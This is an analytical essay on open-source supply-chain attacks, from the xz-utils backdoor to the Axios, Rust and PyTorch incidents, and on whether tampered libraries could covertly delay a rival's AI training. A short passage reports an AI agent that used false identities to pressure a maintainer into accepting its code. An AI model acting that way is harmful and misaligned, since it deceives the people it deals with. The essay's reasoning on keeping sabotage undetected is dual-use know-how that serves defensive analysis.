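By July 2026 nobody had established who was behind the account. In *Half a Second*, an online book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) argued that the operator may never be identified.

Many security experts suspect a government was behind the backdoor. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (Schneier on Security, 2024) stated this as fact within about two weeks of the discovery, calling the case "a major nation-state attack". The argument rests mainly on the attackers' patience and care. The operation lasted more than two years with no visible income, and several invented people seem to have worked together without leaving a trace elsewhere. Many publicly known attacks through open-source packages aim at quick money, for example by installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. A hidden way into a large share of the world's servers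 would be ideal for an intelligence agency.

The backdoor would also be valuable to criminals who extort money from companies, or to a firm that sells hacking tools, and either could have paid for the work. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), a discussion on a security mailing list, Alejandro Colomar counted 690 changes under Jia Tan's name in the xz repository. That is fewer than one a day over the whole period, which one skilled person might manage part-time, even with the work of writing the backdoor. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) nonetheless argues that more than one developer was involved.

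People have also tried to locate Jia Tan by the time zones recorded with the changes. Of the 690 changes Colomar examined, 676 had a time zone eight hours ahead of Universal Time (UTC), which is used in China, the Philippines and part of Russia. The other 14 were two or three hours ahead, as in Eastern Europe, and Colomar suspected that they were made during visits to an intelligence agency. The researchers Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger inferred that Jia Tan was probably in Eastern Europe, because of such inconsistencies and because some of the work was done on Chinese public holidays.

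Joey Hess, another programmer in the discussion, suggested a more ordinary explanation. Collin had merged many of the odd changes himself, and merging may have recorded them in his own time zone. Finland is two hours ahead of UTC in winter and three in summer, so Hess is probably right about most of the 14.

The hours of work are inconclusive too. Another participant found that about 85 percent of the changes came between noon and 5 p.m. UTC. That is 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China, when somebody with a day job might work on a hobby, and the afternoon and early evening in Eastern Europe. Anyone can also set a computer to a false time zone.

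Experts who think a state was responsible disagree about which one. In *Costin Raiu joins the XZ Utils backdoor investigation* (2024), an episode of the podcast Security Conversations, the malware researcher Costin Raiu named North Korea's Lazarus group, China's APT41 and Russia's APT29 as the main suspects. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the case fitted APT29. If the same clues fit three governments, they are poor evidence against any one of them. State authorship is plausible and perhaps the most likely explanation, but the public evidence does not establish it.

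The attacker's purpose is unknown too, because nobody saw what the attacker meant to run through the backdoor. Schneier on Security lists stealing encryption keys and installing malware as possibilities. Control of a server could also have been a first step towards sabotaging whatever ran on it, including an AI project. But no part of the backdoor that Freund described was meant to damage anyone's work. The slow logins and memory errors were accidents, and Jia Tan tried to get rid of the errors, whereas a saboteur who wanted to ruin a training run would have needed a harmful effect that lasted.

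### From a small project into a large one

Jia Tan had to persuade only one overworked volunteer. PyTorch has a larger team, so a newcomer there would face more scrutiny and find it harder to take over the releases. The method might still partly work, because PyTorch chooses its maintainers for the kind of record Jia Tan had built.

The Linux kernel is a more worrying case, because it includes its own copy of xz's decompression code. On 20 March 2024, nine days before Freund's warning, Collin sent the kernel developers a set of changes that named himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of that code. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith, and suggests that Jia Tan may have prompted him. Other maintainers would still have decided whether to accept Jia Tan's later changes, but Jia Tan would have gained a trusted role in the kernel on Collin's recommendation, without first having to earn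 it among the kernel's own developers.

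## How hidden changes have got into widely used projects

Jia Tan got into xz-utils by earning its maintainer's trust. Other attackers have stolen the account of someone already trusted, or tampered with the systems that build and distribute software. Each approach has worked against widely used code, though most of the known changes lasted only hours or days. Most attackers whose aims are known wanted to steal something.

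### Contributors who earn trust

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used false identities to send deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel developers, according to a timeline quoted by Cook (2021), a member of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. The board later investigated and found that none of the flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel (TechRadar, *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*).

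This is encouraging about the kernel's review, but the test was small, and the reviewers did not discover who was behind the patches. The experiment became known because the researchers wrote a paper about it. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued that a saboteur who kept quiet would probably have gone unnoticed. That seems too pessimistic about the code, which did not get in, but fair about the false identities, since an attacker whose patch fails can try again under another name.

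In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then had to recheck 435 of its earlier changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Another LWN reader noted that the board's report thanked 85 developers for this work. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) pointed out that they had still missed an account a visiting student had used to send four patches, a correction nobody would have volunteered if a government had been behind the patches.

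The Minnesota researchers could only propose changes, as any stranger can. Jia Tan could also publish releases, and gaining trust was useful mainly because it brought that authority.

According to AWS's July 2026 report, *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, some attackers now publish a useful package of their own and maintain it for weeks or months before exploiting it. AWS names no such package, so it is hard to judge how common they are. AWS sees the same patience in the xz-utils attack and in the later hijackings of three JavaScript packages, debug, chalk and Axios. This comparison obscures a difference, since the xz-utils attacker earned authority over the project and the hijackers stole theirs.

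### Stolen accounts

In September 2025 an attacker used a fake npm website to trick a maintainer into giving up access to an account. The attacker then published altered versions of at least 18 packages, including debug and chalk. Together the packages had more than two billion downloads a week, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon Links Debug and Chalk npm Hijack to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (2026). The added code ran in web browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker.

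Tampered code can reach a large part of the industry without doing much damage. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the code from one attack reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Socket told The Hacker News that the attacker made only about $600. The code did nothing on most of the computers that received it, presumably because they weren't being used to send cryptocurrency.

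The hijacking of Axios was more dangerous. JavaScript programs use Axios to request data over the web, and estimates of its weekly downloads range from 70 million to more than 100 million. On 31 March 2026 attackers used a maintainer's account to publish two infected versions. These installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of Windows, macOS and Linux computers, according to Microsoft (2026).

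Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers had prepared the malicious component the day before. They had also taken over the maintainer's GitHub account, and used it to delete a public warning about the infected versions. Another Axios contributor tried to respond but didn't have the authority to lock them out, and had to ask npm for help. npm's administrators removed the infected versions about three hours after the attack began.

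Axios releases normally come from an automated process that leaves a signed record of their origin. The attackers published their two infected versions directly, so neither had that record. Software that required it could have rejected both versions immediately, without anyone reading the code.

On 20 August 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account and altered three packages for the Rust programming language: arrayref, internment and append-only-vec. Poireault (2026), in *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attacker made them depend on a new, malicious package and left their main code unchanged. The malicious package ran as soon as a developer built any program that used the altered packages, and searched for browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and developers' credentials.

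Researchers at Wiz published their findings within hours and alerted Rust's security team, which removed the infected versions. Wiz had found arrayref in about 75 percent of cloud environments that run Rust applications. That figure measures the library's popularity rather than infections, because a company was at risk only if it built software with an infected version before the Rust team removed it.

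The PolinRider campaign has gone on for much longer, possibly since February 2025. Its operators pose as employers and send programmers infected coding tests. They also hijack maintainers' accounts and use credentials from infected computers to alter any project the victim can change. In July 2026, Socket counted 162 infected releases across 108 packages, according to SC Media's *North Korean PolinRider supply chain attack targets 108 unique repos*.

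By November the PolinRider campaign had affected more than 7,600 projects on GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026). That total probably overstates the campaign's reach. The security company SafeDep found no evidence that malware from one newly discovered batch, which covered 375 projects belonging to 260 accounts, had spread through the package registries PyPI or npm.

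### North Korea's record of theft

Security companies link the attacks on Axios and the Rust packages, as well as PolinRider, to North Korea. The evidence is strongest for the Axios attack, which Google and Microsoft each attributed to North Korean hackers within two days. Google relied partly on malware it had seen the same group use before. Wiz linked the Rust attack to North Korea because the attack's servers and network traffic closely resembled those in earlier campaigns, including the one against Axios.

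AWS goes further and, with "medium confidence", attributes the attacks involving debug, chalk and a little-known package called typo-crypto to the group that attacked Axios. It cites similar methods, reused code and overlapping network addresses. But The Hacker News points out that AWS doesn't say which evidence connects which incidents. The malicious code in debug and chalk also worked quite differently from the code in Axios. The link is plausible, but outsiders can't check it from what AWS has published.

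The aim in all of these cases appears to have been theft. AWS describes the group's motive as financial, and PolinRider's malware collects developers' credentials, access to cloud services and cryptocurrency. None of the reports describes an attempt to make anyone's software perform worse.

These attacks are good evidence that hackers working for a state can place code in popular packages, and that the code can reach many organisations within hours. The remote-control program in Axios could have been used for sabotage as well as theft, and it could stay on an infected computer after npm had removed the package. But a thief needs malware to stay hidden only long enough to copy a password, while a government that wanted to slow a rival's AI project secretly would need its tampering to stay hidden for much longer.

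### Build and distribution systems

An attacker can also alter code after reviewers have finished with it, or alter a copy they never see. In November 2003 someone tried the second method on Linux. The master copy of the kernel was then kept in BitKeeper, but some developers disliked that system and used a second copy on another server. An intruder apparently broke into that server and added two lines, according to *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a blog post from Princeton University's CITP.

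The lines looked like a routine error check, but because of a single missing character, they would have given full control of the computer to any program that called one of the kernel's functions in an unusual way. The change carried the name of a real kernel developer, who denied making it.

McVoy (2003) announced the discovery to the other developers in *BK2CVS problem*. His company, which made BitKeeper, automatically compared the second copy with its own and found that one file didn't match. According to *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled* (Lemos, 2003), the check caught the change within 24 hours. McVoy, an experienced programmer, posted the two lines without noticing what they did. Other developers worked it out within half an hour, and he replied, "Good eyes, I missed that."

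Nobody has identified the intruder. Torvalds said the change could not have reached an official release, because the people who merged code did not use the second copy. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, thought a distribution that used that copy might have picked up the change. He was more worried that somebody could send Torvalds a patch presented as a bug fix that opened a security hole, which is close to what the Minnesota researchers tried 17 years later.

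In PyTorch's best-known incident, somebody spread a malicious package without needing to break in. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions made every day, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The usual installation tool gave priority to the copy on PyPI, so anyone who used it to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

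The malicious package sent its creator details of the user's computer and copies of files from the home folder, including keys for logging in to other machines. It ran only when a program loaded triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch's developers learned of the problem on the afternoon of 30 December. They removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. The stable releases, which most users install, were unaffected.

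The package's creator claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). That may be true, but a harmless test would not have needed to copy people's login keys.

In 2023, two security researchers used a weakness in PyTorch's build system to gain control of some of its build machines, according to an account they published in January 2024. They first corrected a typo in the project's documentation. PyTorch then treated them as past contributors, whose proposed changes could run on some of these machines without a maintainer's approval.

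The two researchers obtained credentials that would have let them replace PyTorch's published releases. They could probably also have added code to the main version without any real review. They had this access soon after fixing a typo, whereas Jia Tan worked for more than a year to get comparable power. They published no harmful code, but they added one researcher's name to the title of an official release to prove they had access. They reported the weakness to Meta on 9 August 2023. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone at PyTorch had noticed them.

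Meta said in October that it considered the problem mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. After further discussion, Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10 percent for the delay. The researchers wanted PyTorch to require a maintainer's approval for every outsider's proposal, but PyTorch chose to add several other controls instead. The researchers had not studied these controls closely enough to judge how well they work.

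Criminals have since exploited build systems in practice. On 19 March 2026 TeamPCP, the group that security companies also suspect of Mini Shai-Hulud, put malware into Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws. Developers often run Trivy while building their software, when it can access valuable credentials. An executive at a security company told IT Brew that the malware reached thousands of organisations (*Supply-chain attack against open source projects could have big impact*). The attackers went on to use the credentials it stole.

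TeamPCP also targeted LiteLLM, a tool that gives programs a single interface to language models from many companies. Of the projects the group attacked that spring, LiteLLM has the most obvious connection to AI, but it mainly helps people use finished models rather than train new ones. None of these cases involves JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. That is only weak evidence that JAX is safer, since the public didn't know about the weakness in PyTorch's build system until the researchers described it.

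### Large projects and the small ones beneath them

Careful review seems to push attackers toward routes that avoid it. The flawed patches that went through the Linux kernel's ordinary review failed. The 2003 intruder altered a copy of the kernel's code that the reviewers did not work from, and the creator of torchtriton never touched PyTorch's source. The researchers who got into PyTorch's build system could have changed its releases without getting their code past a reviewer. More reviewers would have done little to block these three routes, but automatic checks on where code came from could have helped.

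A small project may have little review for an attacker to avoid. One account can be enough to publish a new version, and the person who notices a problem may be unable to stop it, as happened with Axios. Large projects inherit this weakness from the small ones they depend on.

Axios and arrayref are small projects, but a huge number of other programs use them, so many people could have noticed when something went wrong. An obscure package gets less attention. The infected version of typo-crypto appeared on npm on 31 March 2025, and The Hacker News could still install it on 30 July 2026, almost three months after a public database had listed it as malicious. Few people had downloaded it, and AWS thinks the attackers were using it to practise.

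| Case | How the attacker got in | How long the change was available | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Apparent break-in to a server with a second copy | About a day | An automatic comparison of the two copies |
| Linux, 2020 | Patches under false names | Never reached the main version | Kernel developers did not take the flawed code |
| torchtriton, 2022 | A package with the same name on PyPI | Up to five days | PyTorch removed the affected builds |
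| xz-utils, 2024 | Earned trust | 34 days | Freund investigated slow logins |
| typo-crypto, 2025 | Unclear; the attacker may have created the package | At least 16 months | Still available in July 2026 |
| Axios, 2026 | Stolen account | About three hours | npm's administrators removed it |
| Rust packages, 2026 | Stolen account | About a day at most | Rust's security team removed them after a warning from Wiz |

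The table includes only changes that somebody found, so hidden changes may typically last longer than it suggests. The pattern still makes sense, because the owner of a stolen account is likely to notice releases that somebody else made, and security companies now scan new packages within minutes. Jia Tan's releases came from the expected account, so nobody had that kind of warning.

The differences also affect which precautions work. Security specialists who spoke to IT Brew recommended waiting before installing new versions of open-source packages, and one suggested at least a week. Waiting a week would have protected an AI project from the infected versions of Axios and the Rust packages, and probably from torchtriton, but not from the xz-utils backdoor.

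### AI agents as would-be contributors

Jia Tan got more time than the account thieves by earning trust, but this took more than two years of preparation. AI could make such a campaign much less work. AWS warns that attackers can already use it to produce convincing code, documentation, project histories and fictitious maintainers. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to press a maintainer to accept its code, but that the maintainer had refused.

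If AI agents can write the patches and carry on the conversations, a government would mainly save labour. Where it once needed a skilled team for each project, it could approach hundreds of projects at the same time. It might save less time, because maintainers decide how soon to trust a newcomer. They may also become more suspicious once they know that a helpful stranger and the stranger's supporters could all be the same machine. One maintainer's refusal is little evidence of how hundreds of others would respond, since some of them are as overworked as Collin was.

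## From a tampered library to a damaged AI project

Even if AI agents made it easy to place flaws in hundreds of open-source projects, most of those flaws would probably never damage a rival's AI. The xz-utils backdoor, for example, never reached most servers.

A tampered release damages a rival's AI project only if four more things happen after it is published. The rival has to adopt the affected version, which it may not do if it keeps a private fork or stays on an older version. Its training run has to use the affected part of the code, and much of the software on a cluster goes unused in any one run. The flaw has to do real harm, and the rival's engineers have to miss it until that harm is hard to undo.

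Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(adopt) × P(run | adopt) × P(harm | run) × P(late | harm)

The vertical bar means "given", and "late" means the engineers notice too late or never. The numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Condition | Chance, given the earlier conditions | Chance of getting this far |
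|---|---|---|
| The rival adopts the affected version | 60% | 60% |
| A training run uses the affected code | 50% | 30% |
| The flaw does real harm | 30% | 9% |
| The engineers notice too late | 40% | 3.6% |

The operation in this example succeeds only about once in 28 attempts, even though no single step looks hopeless. That assumes the flaw is already upstream. If the attacker had a one-in-four chance of getting it there, the overall chance of success would fall to 0.9 percent.

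An attacker can't raise the last two probabilities independently, because a flaw that does more harm is also more likely to be noticed. If a more destructive flaw had an 80 percent chance of doing real harm but the engineers missed it only 5 percent of the time, the chance of success would fall from 3.6 to 1.2 percent.

A country with several AI laboratories gives the attacker more targets. If it had five and the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have about a 17 percent chance of harming at least one. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, though, because laboratories that use the same software may all adopt the same bad release or all avoid it. Harming the country's third-best laboratory might also do little to slow the country.

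### Crashes, slow runs and worse models

During a training run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. If the run crashes, engineers load the last checkpoint and continue. With a checkpoint every four hours, a crash sets the project back two hours on average, plus the time it takes to find the cause. Repeated crashes delay the project more, but they give the engineers a strong reason to look for the cause, and an obvious thing to try is going back to an earlier version of the software.

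Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of covert sabotage, including attacks that make AI chips fail more often. Engineers would see each failure but might blame ordinary wear. Such attacks are harder to notice than one large crash, although a project that tracks its failure rate could still spot the increase.

When a flaw lowers the model's quality without stopping the run, every checkpoint saved after the damage began is suspect. The project still loses the time since the last good checkpoint, but its engineers must first work out which checkpoint that is. Suppose they notice a problem on day 60 of a 90-day run. If the damage began on day 40, they can restart from that day's checkpoint and lose 20 days. If it began on the first day, they lose all 60. If they never notice, they finish on time with a weaker model.

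A loss of quality can be converted roughly into lost time. If a flaw wastes a fraction *w* of the training and the project runs longer to make up for it, a run planned for *T* days needs *T*/(1 − *w*) days, which is *Tw*/(1 − *w*) days more than planned.

| Share of training wasted | Extra time on a 90-day run |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 22 hours |
| 5% | About 5 days |
| 20% | About 23 days |
| 50% | 90 days |

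The real delay could be shorter, since a laboratory might accept a slightly weaker model or make up the difference with better data. It could also be longer if the flaw affected the small experiments researchers use to choose their methods, because they might then discard good ideas. Either way, a flaw small enough to look like bad luck would probably delay a single run by days. To cause a delay of months, it would have to waste a large share of the training or go unnoticed through many runs.

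### Would the project's own tests catch it?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a training run's unpredictability to hide sabotage, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider model sabotage "relatively straightforward to detect" through performance monitoring and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). They define model sabotage as an attack that makes an AI system less capable or less efficient.

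One of their examples is an attacker who adds random noise to a model's weights. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record each one's validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data held back from training. Noise in the weights makes the loss jump noticeably above its earlier values.

Banerjee and Aarne focus mainly on poisoned data and altered weights. Their report doesn't cover bugs in training infrastructure, though they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense AI arms race between the United States and China. Their confidence about detection therefore doesn't automatically apply to a tampered library.

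Some of their reasoning does apply to faulty software. A sudden drop in performance is visible whether altered weights or faulty software caused it. But if the software was faulty from the start, the project's engineers have no healthy early part of the run to compare with. They would need another standard, such as a forecast based on smaller runs or the same calculation done on older software.

An accidental error shows how such a comparison can work. To save memory, engineers often feed a batch of training text to a model in smaller pieces and combine the results, a method called gradient accumulation. The outcome should match processing the whole batch at once, but in October 2024 Benjamin Marie, a user of this kind of software, reported that the two differed.

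Developers at Unsloth, which makes software for adapting existing models, traced the problem to a mistake in averaging. The code averaged each piece separately and then averaged the results, so words in short pieces counted more than words in long ones. Hugging Face corrected the error in Transformers.

This supports Hendrycks and colleagues to some extent, because a basic error in popular training code went unnoticed in ordinary use. Models trained with it still worked, so users had no pressing reason to investigate. But somebody found the error by comparing two calculations that should have agreed, which required neither access to a secret project nor any suspicion of sabotage. The damage is hard to estimate, because most users had no correct run to compare with their own, and a leading laboratory with its own training code may never have had the problem.

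Some laboratories also reduce the randomness in their calculations, which makes sabotage harder to hide, as DeepSeek does with its DeepGEMM library. If a calculation is supposed to give the same answer every time, engineers can repeat a suspicious step and can't dismiss a difference as chance. But the same faulty software may give the same wrong answer again, so they still need an independent version to compare with.

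Specifying the size of the damage makes the two views easier to reconcile. Banerjee and Aarne are probably right that a laboratory would notice losing half its training, but a 1 percent loss could easily pass for normal variation. The case for quiet sabotage depends heavily on how large a loss a leading laboratory would overlook, which isn't publicly known.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as their precedent. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant, and fed the operators false data so that the machines seemed to be working normally. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet to buy time for negotiations by causing gradual damage that engineers could not explain.

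An early version of Stuxnet attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a unit of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concluded that this could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious. Someone trying to degrade a training run would face the same trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

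The best-known estimate of the damage from Stuxnet is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced roughly that many in late 2009 or early 2010, possibly because of Stuxnet. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak, so the loss was a little over a tenth of them.

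This model of centrifuge often broke anyway, which helped hide Stuxnet's damage, much as unpredictable training runs might help hide a saboteur's. In a later report quoted in the Iran Times, the same institute estimated that routine operation had also broken about 1,000 machines. But Albright and colleagues still suspected something unusual because so many centrifuges had failed within a short period.

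Experts disagree about how much the broken machines delayed Iran. The institute later concluded that Stuxnet had set back the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not stopped or even delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute, that stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms.

Barzashka (2013) went further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calling the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and arguing that the worm may have helped Iran overall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she argued that Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities, while other countries believed Iran had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly. She acknowledged that enrichment might have grown faster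 without the attack.

A growing stockpile can't rule out a slowdown, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise, but it makes a halt of several years very unlikely. The evidence best fits a temporary slowdown, even though the attackers had enormous resources and precise knowledge of their target.

The effect on an AI project might be smaller still. Iran had to replace broken machines, and the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total. After a bad training run, an AI project still has its chips, so its engineers can correct the software and start again, probably with a better idea of what they are doing.

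### Fast16 and false calculations

A closer precedent became public in April 2026, when the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware that tampered with the calculations of engineering software rather than with machinery. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, SentinelOne believed that small, systematic errors could slow research, degrade engineered systems or even contribute to catastrophic damage.

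SentinelOne named three likely targets, which were programs for crash testing, structural analysis and environmental modelling. Symantec's *Fast16*, a later analysis, confirmed that the crash-testing program, LS-DYNA, was a target and identified a similar one, AUTODYN. It found that fast16 interfered only when these programs simulated high-explosive detonations of the kind used in nuclear weapons research. People running other simulations would have got normal results.

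David Albright, who co-wrote the 2010 estimate of Stuxnet's damage, told Zero Day that the evidence pointed to Iran as the target, though he could not rule out other countries. The name fast16 appears in leaked tools from the US National Security Agency, which suggests that the United States or an ally made it.

The code dates from 2005, five years before the public learned of Stuxnet but only about two before Stuxnet became active, so accounts differ on how much older than Stuxnet it is. Stuxnet's developers were already preparing it in 2005, so Zero Day describes the two operations as contemporaries.

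Albright thinks fast16 was meant to persuade engineers that sound designs had failed, so that they would waste time and lose confidence. He doubts the false results would have caused a dangerous physical accident, because the engineers would have noticed something was wrong and kept trying to correct it. In an AI project, similar damage might appear as weeks of argument over why a promising method didn't work.

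The list of software versions that fast16 could alter is the best clue to how the victims reacted. Symantec found up to ten, and the attackers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers saw strange results and went back to the older version, so the attackers targeted that one too. Symantec treats this as anecdotal evidence, and nobody knows whether the engineers ever found the malware.

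If that interpretation is correct, the engineers did what an AI team would probably do and went back to an old version. This failed because the attackers could still reach the engineers' computers. An upstream saboteur would be in a weaker position. A flaw that first appears in this month's PyTorch is absent from the copy that a laboratory saved last year, so the laboratory could remove the flaw by returning to that copy.

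The fast16 case is good evidence that a government has built software to secretly falsify a rival's calculations, but how well it worked is unknown. Symantec thinks it probably delayed the weapons work, though neither Symantec nor Zero Day offers a measurement. Engineers in 2005 were also less likely to suspect their computers than engineers are now, after Stuxnet. An AI team may blame a software bug long before it suspects an enemy, but fixing the supposed bug would still end the sabotage.

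### Cutting the cluster off from the internet

A laboratory can protect a training cluster by isolating it from the internet, which is called an air gap. An air gap would have made the xz-utils backdoor far less useful, because the attacker had to connect to an infected server to run commands.

An air gap gives much less protection against a harmful flaw in code that the laboratory brings in itself, because engineers still download packages elsewhere and copy them onto the isolated cluster. A flaw that needs no outside instructions can work there just as it would on a connected cluster. Checks during the transfer might catch it.

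Isolation makes the attacker's job harder in other ways, because the attacker can't send new instructions, switch the flaw off or easily learn whether it is working. Stuxnet and fast16 both had to operate in isolated facilities, and both seem to have depended on good intelligence. Zero Day reports that a Dutch agent secretly installed Stuxnet at Natanz in 2007. Symantec's researchers told Zero Day that fast16's makers may have received continuing reports about which software the engineers were using.

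A government with that kind of access to an AI project might not need to tamper upstream, because its agent could alter the laboratory's own copy. Without such access, it would have to guess which version the laboratory had imported and whether the flaw had caused any delay.

### Weeks or years

In one quantitative model of attacks on AI hardware, physical strikes could delay a country's progress towards superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing chips would have little lasting effect in the model, because companies keep installing so many new ones. To cause the longer delays, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories or bomb replacement data centres as they opened. A government could recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to one leading laboratory.

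Software sabotage is unlikely to produce a delay on that scale. By the formula above, a flaw would have to waste about 80 percent of a 90-day run to delay a project by a year, and engineers would hardly overlook that. A flaw that wasted 5 percent of all training for two years, undetected, would cause a delay of about 38 days. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a successful operation would more plausibly delay a laboratory by days or weeks than by years. A delay of several months would require an unusually damaging flaw or an unusually careless laboratory.

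There is little published research to test this against. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory model of how two countries might weaken each other's AI. The model covers chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, but it includes no numerical simulation, and the researchers left poisoned training data for later work.

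A delay of a few weeks would still help a government whose laboratories were almost level with the rival's, especially since tampering with software is cheaper and less provocative than bombing a data centre. The delay would matter much less if the rival were a year ahead, and it would give the attacker no advantage if the same flaw delayed its own laboratories by just as long.

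## The odds that a planted flaw is found

A flaw that wasted 5 percent of a laboratory's training would have to go unnoticed for two years to delay the laboratory by 38 days. Nobody knows how often a planted flaw lasts that long, because so few have been found. Researchers know much more about accidental flaws, and the think tank RAND has studied a private collection of secret ones, many of which nobody else had found.

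### Finding, recognising and publishing

Discovery can involve three separate events: someone finds the flaw, someone recognises that its author put it there on purpose, and someone tells the public. The third event counts as exposure even if nobody can name the author. All three happened within days when Freund traced his slow logins to xz-utils, but they can also happen at different times, or not happen at all.

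*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes a memory error that entered the Linux kernel in 2015. About a year later, a developer removed it while cleaning up the code, without labelling it a security problem. Six months after that, another change brought it back, and developers fixed it again within a month. The error was apparently an accident, but if somebody had planted it, the first clean-up would have ended the sabotage without anyone discovering it.

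An AI laboratory might stop investigating at the same point if its engineers went back to an older version of a library without learning which line was at fault. The attacker would then lose the benefit of the flaw, but the laboratory would not know that it had been planted.

A security service that recognised the flaw as deliberate might still say nothing, because publishing would warn the attacker. It could meanwhile protect its own country's laboratories, watch the account that planted the flaw and look for that account's other work. But silence would leave the country's other companies and its allies running the bad code, so the service would find it harder to stay quiet about a popular library than an obscure one.

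### Who learns first under China's rules

In the United States, programmers who find a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, can generally choose whether to report it. China has had stricter rules since September 2021. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), companies doing business there must report vulnerabilities in software they make or use to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, an open-source library it does not own.

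The industry ministry must share these reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, which is an intelligence agency. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the industry ministry. According to The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, they also may not share it with anyone abroad except a foreign vendor whose product is affected.

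Suppose an American agency planted a backdoor in PyTorch and an engineer at a Chinese laboratory found it. The laboratory could tell PyTorch's maintainers, but it would also have to tell the Chinese government within two days, probably before the public knew about it. Chinese intelligence could then study the backdoor while American laboratories were still running it.

The rules would also help China if it had planted the flaw. A report from a Chinese company would warn the government that the flaw had been found, and might give it a few days to limit the damage. A warning might also come from abroad. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told The Record, in *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (2021), that Western companies that pay for vulnerability reports might have to hand over those they received from Chinese researchers. The United States has no equivalent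 guarantee of early notice.

Coordinating with a product's owner also makes less sense when the owner may have planted the flaw. Freund bypassed the xz project for that reason, but a researcher in China might have had less freedom to do so.

How the Chinese government uses the reports is harder to establish. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown vulnerabilities after the rules took effect, and thought the rules were a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also describe a separate Ministry of State Security database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. China evidently has many people looking for flaws, and the state learns what they find before the public does.

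These arrangements cover only vulnerabilities, but sabotage doesn't require one. A library that averages numbers slightly wrongly can make a model worse without giving anyone a way to break in. A Chinese engineer who found such an error might see no duty to report it, and would probably just post a correction.

### How long accidental flaws last

Researchers usually measure how long a flaw lasted by finding the change that fixed it, tracing back to the change that introduced it, and counting the time between them. Alexopoulos and colleagues automated this for 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, after checking their method on 1,171 whose origins people had already traced. The average vulnerability lasted about four years overall, about two in Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL.

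When Linux developers fix a bug, they often label the fix with the change that introduced the bug. Qu (2026) used these labels to trace about 125,000 kernel bugs in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, a post on a venture fund's blog. More than half of the bugs lasted less than a year, but 4.2 percent lasted more than ten years, and the longest lasted 20.7 years.

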